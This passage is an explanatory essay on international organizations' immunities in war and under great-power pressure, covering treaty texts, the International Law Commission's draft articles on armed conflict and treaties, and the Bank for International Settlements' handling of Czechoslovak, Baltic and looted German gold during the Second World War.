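# International organizations' immunities in war and under great-power pressure

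## What immunities are and who can put pressure on an international organization

An international organization is a body that states create by treaty and that has a legal existence separate from theirs. The United Nations is the best known. Others include the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna, whose inspectors check nuclear sites, and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which central banks own and use. None of them has its own territory or army. An organization's offices are on some state's land, its money is in banks that some state regulates, and its employees are citizens of states that can tax, arrest or draft them. Any of these states could use that power to steer the organization's work. The law protects organizations mainly through immunities, which are rules that bar a state's courts and officials from acting against an organization, its property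 or its staff.

In ordinary times, these rules cause quarrels over taxes and parking fines. Wars and great-power disputes have tested them much harder, from Basel and Geneva in the Second World War to the sanctions of the 2020s. In such cases it is easy to confuse what states had promised in writing, whether any of them broke the promise, and whether the organization could still do its work. These are separate questions because a state can leave an organization unable to function without breaking a treaty, and an organization can keep working despite an open breach. The same questions apply to proposals for a treaty-based body that would develop advanced AI or inspect those who do.

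### Where the rules come from

Member states found an international organization and set its powers through a constituent treaty, which usually has only a sentence or two on immunity. The UN's constituent treaty is its Charter, and Article 105 grants the organization whatever privileges and immunities are "necessary for the fulfilment of its purposes". This gives a judge or a customs officer little guidance, so the United Nations (1946) drew up the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations, which is open to every member and specifies these protections in numbered sections.

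A headquarters agreement similarly fixes an organization's rights, but only in one host state, where the organization has its seat or does its work. The organization makes the agreement with that state. A study by the United Nations Secretariat cites a 1946 arrangement with Switzerland and a 1947 agreement with the United States. Newer and smaller organizations rarely draft their agreements from scratch. According to *Convention on Privileges and Immunities of Specialized Agencies* (1988), an annotated reprint by the Union of International Associations, the UN's conventions have often served as the model when a government invites a new organization to settle on its territory.

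Inviolability is narrower than immunity. It bars officials from entering an organization's premises or seizing its archives without its consent. The 1987 headquarters agreement between the BIS and Switzerland, reprinted in the BIS's *Basic Texts* (2019), provides for both inviolability, which keeps Swiss officials out of the bank's buildings unless it expressly agrees, and immunity from jurisdiction, which prevents Swiss courts from hearing most lawsuits against it. The agreement allows some suits, including those by customers over banking transactions and by people hit by the bank's cars.

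The usual justification for these immunities is that an organization needs to be independent of any single state. This also limits them, since an organization gets only the immunities its work requires. The 1946 convention applies the same reasoning to individuals. Officials hold their immunity in the UN's interest, and the Secretary-General has a duty to waive it where it would obstruct justice and waiving it would not harm the UN's interests. Another motive was financial. In a drafting history of the convention, the United Nations quotes a Canadian draft of November 1945 that listed among its purposes sparing members' contributions from "financial burdens". Without tax exemption, a host state could divert part of every other member's dues into its own treasury.

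### Four texts and one mention of war

Four texts, written over forty years, recur in the history of these immunities. The earliest is the Covenant (1919), the founding treaty of the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor in Geneva. The next two are Article 10 of the *Constituent Charter of the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) and the UN's 1946 convention. The last is the *Agreement on the Privileges and Immunities of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1962), which the agency's Board of Governors approved in 1959 and Britain printed three years later.

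| Text | What it protects | Against what | Mention of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of Nations Covenant, Article 7 | Members' representatives and League officials on League business; buildings and other property they occupy | Whatever diplomatic immunity and inviolability exclude; no list | None |
| BIS charter, Article 10 | The bank's property and assets; deposits and other funds in its care | Seizure, requisition, confiscation, limits on moving gold or currency, and similar measures | "in time of peace and in time of war" |
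| United Nations convention, sections 2 and 3 | Premises; property and assets anywhere, whoever holds them | Lawsuits, search, seizure and any other interference | None |
| IAEA agreement, sections 3 and 4 | The same as the UN convention, plus property in the agency's custody | The same as the UN convention | None |

Of the four charters, only the bank's mentions war. Governments set up the bank as part of a settlement of German reparations after the First World War. It was to hold gold and currency for central banks whose countries might fight each other again, and the charter most likely mentions war because these depositors needed assurance that their money would be safe if that happened. Otherwise, the bank's charter gives the least protection of the four. Article 10 protects only assets and has no rule against police entering the building or against arresting the staff. The bank's premises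 in Basel became expressly inviolable only with the headquarters agreement of 1987.

The League's founders had been through a war even more recently, but they too left war out of Article 7 of the Covenant. They were planning for an organization that would be involved in the next war. Under Article 16, a member that went to war in breach of its promises was deemed to have committed an act of war against all the others, who had to cut off trade with it at once. Article 7's one practical precaution was to let the League's Council move the seat away from Geneva at any time.

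The UN and IAEA texts do not mention war, but they forbid interference without any limit of time, so on their face they apply in war as in peace. Their silence still leaves room for argument. They prohibit interference by "executive, administrative, judicial or legislative action", which sounds like the conduct of a government at home. An army is part of the executive, so the words can be read to cover soldiers, but a commander's lawyer has more room to dispute that reading than the BIS wording would leave. Further disputes concern whether a treaty of this kind survives the outbreak of war between its parties, and whether military necessity can ever excuse entry into inviolable premises.

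The 1946 and 1959 texts both give officials and their families the same help in getting home during an international crisis as diplomats receive. This protects the people but does little for the organization once its staff have left.

In a protocol signed at Brussels in 1936, which the BIS also reprints, sixteen governments, not including Germany, conceded that the explicit clauses of 1930 "only imperfectly express the intention" behind them. The protocol extended the immunity to property that another institution held in the bank's name or on its instructions. This mattered because the bank kept gold in other central banks' vaults.

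### Only the parties are bound

A treaty binds only the states that accept it. This is the most important limit on treaty immunities, and it is easy to miss when a treaty purports to protect assets "wherever located".

Switzerland made the *Convention respecting the Bank for International Settlements* (1930) with Germany, Belgium, France, the United Kingdom, Italy and Japan. Switzerland promised in it to grant the bank a charter with the force of law, and never to repeal or amend that charter without the agreement of the other six states. Article 10 is therefore primarily a Swiss promise. The creditor powers and Germany made a parallel promise in the Hague Agreement of the same date. This promise also covered peace and war, added protection against censorship and reprisals, and applied to the bank's assets "on the territory of, or dependent on the administration of, the Parties".

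The United States did not sign the convention or, as far as the 1936 list of governments shows, the agreement behind it. The American founders named in the bank's charter were private institutions: J. P. Morgan & Company, the First National Bank of New York and the First National Bank of Chicago. The US government had made no commitment, so these treaties gave gold or dollars that the BIS kept in New York no protection from the US Treasury, in peace or in war.

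The United States was not bound by the League's immunities either. The notes to the U.S. State Department's *The Covenant of the League of Nations* quote a 1921 treaty with Germany under which the Covenant did not bind the United States. Its delay in accepting the UN's immunities was odder, because it was now the host. It was a party to the Charter from the start, but the United Nations treaty series (1970) dates its accession to the 1946 convention to 29 April 1970, twenty-four years after the General Assembly adopted the text. Under its reservations, American citizens and permanent residents on the UN's staff would have no immunity from the draft or from US income tax on their UN pay.

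Joining the IAEA does not bring a state into the 1959 agreement on the agency's immunities. The agreement had 100 parties in March 2025, according to the agency's status list (IAEA, 2025). Iran accepted it in 1974. The United States, France and Israel had not accepted it, and the list shows no acceptance for dozens of other countries. Austria is not a party either, but a separate headquarters agreement covers its duties as host to the agency in Vienna. A state may attach reservations when it accepts the agreement, and may later withdraw on one year's notice while remaining a member of the agency.

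A state outside the treaty may still have obligations. It may have made a narrower promise elsewhere, as the United States had in the Charter. Lawyers also disagree about whether some of these immunities have become customary law, the unwritten rules that bind states generally. A state can also protect an organization by its own statute. The Congressional Research Service's *Immunities Accorded to Foreign Diplomats, Consular Officers, and Employees of International Organizations* (2008) lists one such law, the International Organizations Immunities Act, alongside the 1946 convention and the headquarters agreement as a basis of immunity in the United States. But the legislature can repeal a statute without needing agreement from anyone abroad.

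Even for a party to the agreement, the remedy for a breach is slow. Under the 1930 convention, a dispute between Switzerland and another signatory over the convention's meaning goes to an arbitral tribunal. Under the IAEA agreement, a dispute between the agency and a member that isn't settled some other way goes to the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion, which both sides must accept as decisive. Neither agreement gives the organization a way to keep its building or its gold while the dispute is being decided.

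### Four sources of pressure

The host state is the closest source of pressure. Its police guard the door, its consulates issue the visas, and its parliament can change the law under which the organization operates. The founders of the BIS took that last danger seriously enough to make Switzerland give up, in the 1930 convention, the power to change the bank's charter alone. Immunities are strongest against the host state because it has usually signed the agreement that grants them, the organization is within its reach every day, and the texts forbid the acts that tempt a host, such as a search or a tax demand. They are weaker against a host that simply stops helping.

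A belligerent, or state at war, may or may not be a member of the organization. It can seize assets, occupy the building or cut the roads and cables that lead to it. It can also conscript its own nationals who work there. The IAEA agreement exempts officials from military service in their own countries only if their names are on a list that the country concerned has approved. A state at war may call up its other nationals on the staff, and the agency can request a temporary deferment where essential work would otherwise stop. A government could thus remove specialists from the agency during a war without breaching the agreement.

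Immunities offer almost no protection against a dominant member, because it exerts pressure through the organization's constituent treaty. A large contributor can withhold money, block an appointment, outvote the rest or threaten to leave. For example, any member of the League of Nations could withdraw on two years' notice once it had met its obligations, and would then stop paying its share of the expenses. A court cannot treat an exit that the treaty permits as interference with the organization's property. If an organization depends on a few rich members, a threat to leave may put more pressure on it than a police raid would.

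The remaining source of pressure is a state that controls money or supplies the organization needs, whether or not that state is a member. The BIS is vulnerable in this way under Article 19 of its own statutes. Before it carries out a financial operation in a central bank's market or currency, its board must give that central bank a chance to object, and a timely objection stops the operation. The UN has much stronger protection on paper, because section 5 of its convention lets it hold any currency and move it anywhere, whatever exchange controls a member may have. But section 5 binds governments, and the UN still needs a commercial bank to hold its account. That bank is not a party to the convention and might close the account for fear of a penalty from a powerful foreign government. If that government has not joined the convention either, the UN can invoke section 5 only against states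 that did not cause the problem.

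## What war does to founding treaties and headquarters agreements

A government at war with a fellow member of an international organization may claim that the war has released it from the organization's constituent treaty. This claim would once have had good legal authority behind it. In *The Louis* (1817), the British High Court of Admiralty called treaties "perishable things" whose obligations "are dissipated by the first hostility". On this view, war ended the legal relations that enemies had built up in peacetime, and they had to make new ones after the fighting.

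Courts gradually gave this view up. The commentary to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on the effects of armed conflicts on treaties* (2011) describes the change; the commission is a body of legal experts that drafts rules for the UN General Assembly. The US Supreme Court held in 1823 that war at most suspends a treaty meant to create permanent rights. In *Karnuth v. United States* (1929) it sorted treaties by subject, saying that boundary settlements, land rights and rules for wartime stayed in force, while treaties of friendship and alliance did not. It also warned that the law was "still in the making". France's highest civil court ruled in 1943 that the outbreak of war had not suspended a treaty giving Italians in France equal rights as tenants, but in 1949 it ruled that the same treaty had lapsed.

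Those treaties had two parties each, whereas a constituent treaty usually has many, and some of them will stay out of any given war. In letters of January 1948, the American and British governments both wrote that war had not abolished non-political multilateral treaties, although it had interrupted their operation between enemies. The American government added that the treaties had stayed in force between belligerents and neutrals.

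The general code on treaties, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), expressly leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties. The Institut de Droit International, a private association of international lawyers, resolved in *The Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (1985) that armed conflict does not automatically end or suspend treaties between the states fighting it, and that a treaty establishing an international organization "is not affected".

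### The 2011 draft articles

The International Law Commission built on that resolution. Under Article 3 of its draft, the outbreak of war does not end or suspend treaties "ipso facto" (by itself). The commission considered a general presumption that treaties survive, but decided against it because it doubted that existing law went that far. Article 3 therefore only removes the old assumption that war ends treaties. A presumption of survival applies to particular kinds of treaty, and a state can rebut it.

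To find out what happens to a treaty, a lawyer works through the next four articles in order. If the treaty has its own provision for armed conflict, that provision is decisive under Article 4. The 1930 promise by Germany and the creditor powers to respect the assets of the BIS in peace and in war is such a provision and would probably settle the matter. If the treaty has no such provision, the ordinary rules of treaty interpretation apply under Article 5. If these give no answer, the lawyer turns to the factors in Article 6, which are the treaty's subject, purpose, content and number of parties, and the extent, intensity and length of the conflict. A civil war counts for more if outside states are heavily involved. Article 7 then refers to an annex of twelve categories of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue, "in whole or in part", during armed conflict.

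Category (j) in the International Law Commission's annex is "Treaties which are constituent instruments of international organizations". The Commission reasoned that an organization has a legal existence apart from its members, so its founding treaty resembles one that sets up a permanent regime, such as the neutralization of a territory. The presumption that these treaties continue during war is limited, because the commentary leaves it to the organization's own rules whether members go on taking part, whether the organization suspends its activities, and whether it dissolves. A constituent treaty can therefore remain in force while the organization has suspended its activities.

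Conventions on immunities, such as the UN's 1946 convention, have no category of their own. A lawyer defending one in wartime would have to classify it as a multilateral law-making treaty or argue by analogy from the category for diplomatic relations. The analogy is attractive because the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations obliges a host to protect an enemy's embassy "even in case of armed conflict", though the 1946 convention has no such wording.

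Under Article 9 of the *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, a state that wants to end, suspend or leave a treaty because of a war must notify the other parties or the depositary that keeps the treaty's records. The notice takes effect when the other parties receive it, unless it names a later date. Any of them may object within a reasonable time, and the states must then seek a settlement through negotiation, arbitration, a court or some other peaceful means. The question stays open until they reach one. Lucius Caflisch, the commission's second rapporteur on the subject, explains in his introduction to the Articles that a state that gives no notice remains bound by the treaty. Under Article 12, a state loses the right to give notice if it has accepted the treaty's continuation by its conduct, and a government that kept voting and paying its dues well into a war could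 be accused of having done so.

### Headquarters agreements are outside the articles

The draft articles cover only "relations between States under a treaty", so they do not govern a headquarters agreement, which a state makes with an organization. The commentary to Article 1 confirms this. The International Law Commission excluded treaties between states and organizations because including them would have complicated the work, and because organizations "rarely if ever engage in armed conflict". Because of this exclusion, the annex's category of treaties on international criminal justice omits the agreements that the UN made with Cambodia, Lebanon and Sierra Leone to set up criminal courts.

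That reasoning is rather weak for headquarters agreements, because the host state has to perform the agreement and may go to war even if the organization never does. The commission conceded that a war could affect an organization as a third party and that some of its own articles might apply by analogy, but it left the subject for possible future work.

The exclusion may also apply to part of the immunity conventions. Where an organization is a party to a treaty alongside states, the draft articles govern only what the states owe each other. The IAEA agreement of 1959 includes provisions on disputes between the agency and a member, which suggests that members owe some of their duties under it to the agency directly. If so, the draft articles do not determine how war affects those duties.

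The effect of war on a headquarters agreement therefore depends first on the agreement's own clauses, especially any clause on notice, and then on the general law of treaties. The closest written version of that law is the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties between States and International Organizations* (1986), but it is not in force and, like the 1969 convention, it leaves open how the outbreak of hostilities affects treaties.

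An organization and its host also owe each other a duty of good faith. The main authority is the International Court of Justice's *Interpretation of the Agreement of 25 March 1951* (1980), which arose from proposals to move the World Health Organization's regional office in Alexandria out of Egypt. The agreement with Egypt had a clause requiring negotiation and two years between notice and termination, and the organization's members could not agree whether it applied to a move. The court found that Egypt and the organization owed each other cooperation and good faith, both because Egypt was a member and because it was the host. They had to consult about the conditions of any transfer, and the court set out principles for negotiation and notice. A host that told an organization to leave overnight would have difficulty reconciling that demand with the opinion. But the dispute was over a peacetime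 move, so the opinion is only indirect authority for what a host owes while it is at war.

### Exits that do not depend on war

Article 18 of the draft preserves the ordinary grounds for ending or suspending a treaty, and a belligerent may find them more useful than relying on the war as a ground. Withdrawal is the simplest, because a state that uses a withdrawal clause needs no reason and only has to wait out the notice period. If the treaty has no such clause, the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* allows withdrawal only where the parties meant to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies it, and requires twelve months' notice.

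Material breach means repudiating a treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. The other parties to a multilateral treaty can then unanimously suspend or end it, either for the offender alone or for everyone. The breach must be of the same treaty they want to suspend or end. A member that invades its neighbour violates the UN Charter but may still be complying fully with a convention on nuclear inspection.

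Impossibility requires the loss or destruction of something indispensable to performing the treaty, and a temporary loss only suspends the treaty. A shelled office would rarely qualify, since an organization can rent another. Fundamental change of circumstances is even narrower. The parties must not have foreseen the change, and it must both remove an essential basis of their consent and radically transform the obligations they have yet to perform. A state cannot invoke either ground if it caused the situation by breaching an obligation to another party to the treaty, whether under that treaty or other international law. An unlawful attacker thus has trouble relying on the effects of its own war. For a constituent treaty, any special rules of the organization take precedence over all these grounds.

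### Three members and a war

Suppose that states A, B and H found a body to inspect chemical plants, headquartered in H. The founding treaty has no clause on war or on suspending a member. H and the body also have a headquarters agreement, which either can end on two years' notice. A then attacks B, and H stays neutral.

The constituent treaty presumably remains in force among all three. If A gives notice that it is ending the treaty, B and H can object. Article 15 bars an aggressor from ending, leaving or suspending a treaty for its own benefit, but according to the International Law Commission, the UN Security Council makes the final decision on who the aggressor is. If A or a close ally has a veto there, the Council may never make that decision. Article 14 lets a state acting in self-defence suspend whatever in a treaty is incompatible with that defence. B could therefore probably refuse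 inspectors of A's nationality at a plant that supplies B's army, but it could not use Article 14 to end the treaty.

A keeps its vote and still owes its dues, because the draft articles leave participation to the body's own rules, and in this example those rules have no provision for removing it. The representatives of Iran and Iraq likewise continued to sit together in the UN's plenary bodies during the two countries' war in the 1980s. The arrangement is more awkward in a body of three, because if decisions need unanimity, A can block all of them without breaching anything. B and H could try to suspend A for material breach if it also shut out the inspectors. Or they could found a new body without it, much as the Soviet Union and its allies remade the Danube regime in 1948 without some of the original parties.

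The war gives H no reason to alter, suspend or end the headquarters agreement, since H and the body are its only parties and neither is fighting. H's duties as a neutral, which Article 17 leaves intact, may still affect what it lets the body do from its territory.

If H enters the war on B's side, the constituent treaty continues as before, and H acquires the same right as B to suspend parts of it in collective self-defence. The effect on H's headquarters agreement with the body is harder to judge. H is at war with A, not with the body, but A's delegates come to H's capital and some of the body's staff are A's citizens. H would argue that Article 14 applies by analogy and lets it suspend the clauses that protect these delegates and staff. The body would reply that the commission left such agreements out of its articles, that this agreement has a notice clause, and that H must at least consult.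 H's argument supports a narrow measure, such as confining A's delegates to the area around the seat, better than it supports closing the body down.

A's ability to vote would then depend on whether H let its delegates in or the body let them vote from abroad. A would still owe its dues even if H's banks had frozen its money, because a frozen account is not the loss of something indispensable to the treaty and A started the war that led to the freeze. If H had been the attacker, Article 15 could stop H from using the war to escape the constituent treaty, but it would not directly protect the headquarters agreement.

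Finally, suppose that A occupies H. The draft articles cover occupation even where the occupied state offers no armed resistance. The constituent treaty continues and H remains a member, because occupation does not make H's territory part of A. The body must then decide which government represents H. If it accepts one that A has installed, A in effect controls two of the three votes. A still owes its own dues.

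H also remains a party to the headquarters agreement, which contains the body's most detailed protections, but H's lawful government can no longer post a guard or issue a visa. At most this suspends H's duties until the occupation ends. In the meantime A, which never signed the agreement, controls the street outside the building. The body has to rely on any immunity clause in its constituent treaty, any wider convention that A has accepted, customary law, and the limits that the law of war sets for an occupier.

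### How much practice supports the articles

The draft articles are open to the obvious criticism that they codify very little practice, and their commentary contains much of the evidence for it. The International Law Commission expected little information from states and called relevant practice "unusually difficult" to identify. Its annex relies heavily on American practice and on the opinions of writers. The court decisions it collected are mostly about leases, inheritances and legal costs, and it warned that national courts may take guidance from their own governments. It cited no court decision on whether a constituent treaty had survived a war. For these treaties, it relied only on the comparison with permanent regimes, the resolution of 1985, and "scant evidence of practice to the contrary".

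The letters of 1948 give less support than they seem to for the commission's general proposition that war does not affect a constituent treaty. One of the British examples was the air navigation convention of 1919, which had set up a standing body of member states, and the British view was that war suspended such a convention between enemies.

States have not turned the articles into a treaty. Caflisch (2011), in *Note on the recommendation to be made to the General Assembly*, classed Articles 1 to 7 and the annex as the controversial core of the draft. He expected states under the stress of war to find it hard to submit to rules fixed in advance, and he advised postponing any conference. The General Assembly discussed the subject in 2011 and again in 2014, when it postponed until 2017 the question of what form the articles should take.

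Caflisch also gave part of the reply, arguing that states and courts can apply the rules without a convention and that a failed conference would have discredited the rules. The survival of treaties would help explain the thin record, because nobody has a reason to go to court over a treaty that continues through a war. This is a fair point about constituent treaties, since a government that thought war had ended its membership would probably have announced it. But there would also be few cases or announcements if the belligerents had ignored the organization until the war was over. The record is therefore better evidence that constituent treaties outlast wars than that belligerents honour them during the fighting. It provides no evidence about headquarters agreements, on which the commission took no position.

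## The Bank for International Settlements in wartime Basel

The BIS operated throughout the Second World War under a charter that expressly protected its assets in wartime. The German reparations it was founded to handle had ended in 1932, and it had become a bank for central banks. It took their deposits, shipped and exchanged their gold, and hosted monthly meetings of their governors.

Central banks were also its main owners. The BIS's *Introductory Note on the Bank for International Settlements 1930–1945* (1997) lists the founders as the central banks of Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and the United Kingdom. The US Federal Reserve was entitled to join them but did not do so until 1994. Nineteen more European central banks bought shares within two years. The governors of the main central banks sat on the board, so in September 1939 the heads of the Reichsbank (Germany's central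 bank), the Bank of France and the Bank of England were fellow directors. Neither Germany nor Britain gave up its seats.

The bank also had much more money at stake in Germany than anywhere else. In September 1939 it had assets of 509 million Swiss gold francs (its unit of account), of which 294 million were in German investments that dated from the reparations plan.

### Running the bank without board meetings

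The directors met in June 1939 and, according to the BIS's online history, regular meetings did not resume until December 1946. The bank suspended every meeting that would have required people from belligerent countries to attend, and it posted the directors anything they had to decide, such as the annual accounts. The British directors would have stayed away in any case, because the Chancellor of the Exchequer promised Parliament that they would not meet the German members during the war (Hansard, the record of British parliamentary debates, 1939). Six months later, when a member of parliament asked him who was directing the bank's policy, he said he did not know (Hansard, 1940).

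Thomas McKittrick, an American, had become president of the bank on 1 January 1940. The senior managers under him, according to a BIS archive guide (1998), included Roger Auboin, general manager from 1938 to 1958; Paul Hechler, a German, assistant general manager from 1935 to 1945; and Per Jacobsson, a Swede, the economic adviser. The United States was neutral when McKittrick took the job, but from December 1941 he and Hechler were running the bank together while their countries were at war with each other. Time's wartime profile, *Mr. McKittrick of Basel*, called him "a neutral in office hours" and described him presenting the annual report in an empty board room and then accepting it himself.

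Both sides tolerated this. According to *U.S. and Allied Efforts To Recover and Restore Gold and Other Assets* (Slany 1997), a US government study, Hechler told an American Treasury official in February 1941 that the bank's officers wanted it to survive as a centre of future financial cooperation, and that they wanted McKittrick because he kept up a link with the United States. He was re-elected in 1942 with German acquiescence.

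That acquiescence mattered because Germany's conquests had changed the ownership of the bank. In a House of Commons debate in October 1942, the MP George Strauss said that Germany controlled more than 70 per cent of the central banks' shares and 12 of the 16 directors, either directly or through countries it dominated. The Chancellor had estimated German control at only 50 per cent. Without meetings, a German majority had few chances to vote on daily business, but it could presumably have blocked McKittrick's re-election.

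The bank could still work, but it had much less to do. Its foreign exchange turnover fell from 348 million Swiss gold francs in 1939–40 to 4 million in 1943–44. It kept paying dividends from a reserve until the reserve ran out. From May to October 1940 it operated from a hotel in Château d'Oex, away from the border, in line with a Swiss plan to evacuate exposed regions if fighting came.

### What the neutrality rules covered

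On 18 December 1939 the bank sent its members and correspondents a written code of conduct. Its *Tenth Annual Report* (1940) states that the bank had already observed these rules since September. The rules were meant to limit it to operations that were "above reproach both from the point of view of belligerents and neutrals".

The bank promised not to carry out financial operations for a belligerent's central bank in the market or currency of an enemy country. It would not sell its own assets in a belligerent country to pay that country's enemy, or hold gold or other assets there in its own name for the enemy's central bank. To stop customers from getting round these rules through an intermediary, it would demand statements from its correspondents before a transaction.

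These rules concerned business that crossed from one side of the war to the other, so a belligerent could still trade with the bank in a neutral place and a neutral currency. In October 1939 the bank sold the Reichsbank two tonnes of gold in Berne for just under 10 million Swiss francs, and the gold went to Berlin on 6 November, all within the rules. Over the whole war the bank sold 5.5 tonnes of gold to the Reichsbank, 17.6 tonnes to the Federal Reserve Bank and 0.6 tonnes to the Bank of England.

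Following its neutrality rules could lead the BIS to help one side. When war broke out, the Reichsbank had about 60 kilograms of gold in London, in an account that the BIS ran for international postal payments. Under its own code, the BIS could not keep holding German gold in Britain, so it moved the account to Berne on 14 October 1939. According to the BIS's *Note on gold operations involving the Bank for International Settlements* (1997), the Bank of England would not have known whose gold it was. The amount was tiny, but the move put enemy property out of Britain's reach.

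The code did not cover who may sign for a central bank once a foreign army controls its head office, although the BIS had faced that problem nine months earlier.

### The Czechoslovak gold

The gold that Czechoslovakia had deposited with the BIS was at the Bank of England in London, in an earmarked account in the BIS's name. Earmarking means that particular bars belong to the depositor, and the BIS must return those same bars on demand.

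German troops occupied Prague on 15 March 1939. Within days the Czechoslovak National Bank ordered the BIS to transfer its gold to the Reichsbank, and on 22 March the BIS moved 23.1 tonnes (1,845 bars) to the Reichsbank's BIS account in London. The Reichsbank emptied that account by the end of the month. This transfer was larger than all the new gold the Reichsbank deposited with the BIS during the war.

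The BIS now accepts that the Czechoslovak bank gave the order under duress, but says this came out later. According to a press article reposted by the website CIBUK, armed German soldiers threatened to kill the Czech directors unless they sent the order. The managers in Basel may well not have known about the soldiers in the building, but they knew that a foreign army was in Prague, which was reason enough to ask whether the directors were free to refuse.

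In the bank's defence, the order came from the gold's owner, and a bank that chooses which customers' orders to honour on political grounds will soon lose its claim to neutrality. But paying at once was also a political choice, and it risked more harm than waiting. If the order had turned out to be genuine, a delay would have lost Czechoslovakia only some time, whereas the immediate payment lost it the gold.

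Immunity did not help the depositor here, because no government seized anything from the BIS. The bank's immunities restrained outside governments but not the account's owner, and an occupier that captures the owner's office can issue orders in the owner's name. Immunity may even have helped Germany, because the BIS could have challenged a British order freezing gold held in its name as a breach of the Hague Agreement.

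### The Baltic gold

The Soviet Union annexed Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania in the summer of 1940 and tried to obtain the gold that their central banks held abroad. The Bank of Lithuania says that nearly all the countries concerned refused to hand it over, because they did not recognize the annexation.

The BIS was one of the custodians and probably refused as well. Its archive guide lists a file on Baltic gold deposits and claims that runs from 1940 to 1967, but does not give the decision or the reasons. The other evidence is indirect. Dividends due to the three Baltic central banks were blocked from the financial year 1940–41, and in 1992 Lithuania got back the BIS shares it had owned since 1931. All of this fits poorly with a transfer like the Czechoslovak one.

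The bank may have learned from the outcry over Prague. A less flattering explanation is that the Soviet Union had no seat on the bank's board, while Germany was a founder and held about half of the bank's money. The neutrality code cannot have been the reason, since it dealt with countries at war with each other and the Soviet Union had annexed the Baltic states without a declared war.

The bank did not treat all captured central banks alike after 1940. It also blocked the dividends of the Norwegian, Greek and Yugoslav central banks. But from 1941 to 1944 it paid the dividends of the Dutch central bank and the bank of Bohemia-Moravia, the German-run part of Czechoslovakia, through the Reichsbank. The Reichsbank deducted the amount of these dividends from the monthly interest it owed the BIS, so Germany had less to send to Basel.

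A British government order covered all Baltic assets in the country, including gold and bank balances (Hansard, 1940), and the Soviet government objected to it. Britain never sent the gold to Moscow. In June 1967 it sold 460,220 ounces for £5.8 million (Hansard, 1969). The Prime Minister later said that the proceeds had gone to British investors and property holders with claims for lost assets, under a settlement with the Soviet Union (Hansard, 1988). Lithuania reclaimed its holdings from the Bank of England in March 1992, after more than fifty years.

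A central bank under occupation could thus be better off if the state where its gold was held froze the account, although the BIS's immunities were meant to prevent such interference. But the government that froze the gold could later use it for its own purposes. A custodian could offer similar protection without a freeze if its deposit contracts let it suspend all orders from a bank under occupation, including orders that appear properly authorized.

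### The dollars in New York

Before the war, New York looked like the safest place for European gold. The BIS moved about 130 tonnes there for eight central banks between October 1938 and June 1940. But Slany reports that the United States had turned down a pre-war effort by several member countries to guarantee that BIS funds could move freely in war as well as in peace.

During the war the US government froze the assets of many foreign countries and their citizens, and released money by licence. In July 1942 the BIS asked to transfer $1 million from its New York account to the Swiss National Bank, and the US government refused. The Treasury suspected the bank of shifting assets to neutral countries to escape American controls. Dean Acheson, an assistant secretary of state, gave the broader reason that the Axis powers might seize control of the bank, directly or indirectly, and run it in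 their own interests.

The refusal broke no treaty obligation, because the United States was not a party to the 1930 agreements. A party would have found it hard to defend. Acheson's reason was also serious. He was asking who really controlled the account holder, a question to which the BIS had no satisfactory answer when it paid out Czechoslovakia's gold.

The US Treasury also used the blocked funds as leverage. In April 1948 it told the bank's officials that it would release the funds if the bank settled the question of looted gold, and the two sides reached an agreement in May.

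### Whose interests the bank's neutrality served

The directors had agreed in 1939 that the bank should survive to help with reconstruction after the war. British ministers had a narrower reason for staying in, which was to keep Britain's rights under a 1930 agreement with the bank (Hansard, 1940). In the 1942 debate, the MP Geoffrey Hutchinson added that withdrawing the British directors would leave McKittrick surrounded by the Axis and hand them the bank. He challenged Strauss to name one unneutral act since the war began. Strauss's main complaint about the bank's recent conduct was its annual report, which German newspapers had quoted approvingly on interest rates and plans for the post-war economy. Two months later, the Chancellor assured MPs that the bank had given enemy countries no new credits since the war began (Hansard, 1942).

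After the war, American officials disagreed about the bank. In December 1945 the US military government in Germany concluded that Axis interests had dominated it. The military government accused the bank of accepting looted gold, passing financial intelligence to the Reichsbank, and helping the Reichsbank rescue assets that neutral countries might block. It also accused the bank of paying dividends to occupied countries when the Nazis were certain to confiscate them. A Federal Reserve study of June 1947 concluded that nobody had proved deliberate collaboration and recommended keeping the bank.

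Later writers have been just as divided. The historian Neville Wylie, in *Gold looting by Germany was ignored*, argues from archive material that the Bank of England repeatedly refused to act on evidence of collaboration between the BIS and the Reichsbank. If he is right, the ministers' assurances to parliament are less reliable, since they presumably relied on the Bank of England for much of what they knew. Wrenn (2022), in the master's thesis *The Bank for International Settlements*, goes further and asks whether Germany could have occupied so many countries without financial help from the BIS and the Swiss National Bank. The BIS's help, at least, seems unlikely to have been essential, because the bank's own figures show that most of its business had disappeared by 1942.

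Wrenn also criticizes Gianni Toniolo's history based on the bank's archives, *Central Bank Cooperation at the Bank for International Settlements, 1930–1973* (2005). He calls it a "treasure trove" of detail but "notably protective of the Bank's reputation". Historians can check some of Toniolo's account against records of individual German transactions. The BIS usually destroys routine customer records after ten years, but it kept those of the Reichsbank and the three Baltic central banks.

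The charge of deliberate collaboration is harder to sustain than the charge that the bank's neutrality favoured Germany in practice. The assurance about new credits did not answer the charge of favouring Germany, because Germany was already the bank's largest debtor and could get gold and Swiss francs from it without borrowing more. The bank saw its wartime job as protecting its members' pre-war financial interests, the largest of which was the money in Germany. The Reichsbank kept paying interest on that money throughout the war, mostly in gold. If McKittrick had refused the gold, he would probably have cut off most of the bank's income.

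## Looted gold at the Bank for International Settlements

Some of the gold that the Reichsbank paid to the BIS had come from the central banks of countries that Germany occupied. In its 1997 note on gold operations, the BIS put the Reichsbank's new deliveries between September 1939 and May 1945 at 13,542 kilograms. Investigators later identified 3,738 kilograms of this, about 28 per cent, as monetary gold looted from other central banks.

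### How the gold moved

The BIS had no vault in Basel and kept its German gold at the Swiss National Bank in Berne. The Reichsbank sent bars to its own account there and then had them moved to an account it held with the BIS, also in Berne. A delivery to the BIS was therefore a transfer between two accounts at the same central bank.

Until August 1940 the Reichsbank put its new gold, 2,270 kilograms in all, into earmarked accounts, where the BIS owed it those same bars. From September 1940 it used a sight account, which worked like an ordinary bank balance. The BIS owed the Reichsbank a certain weight of gold and could pay it with any bars of the same type.

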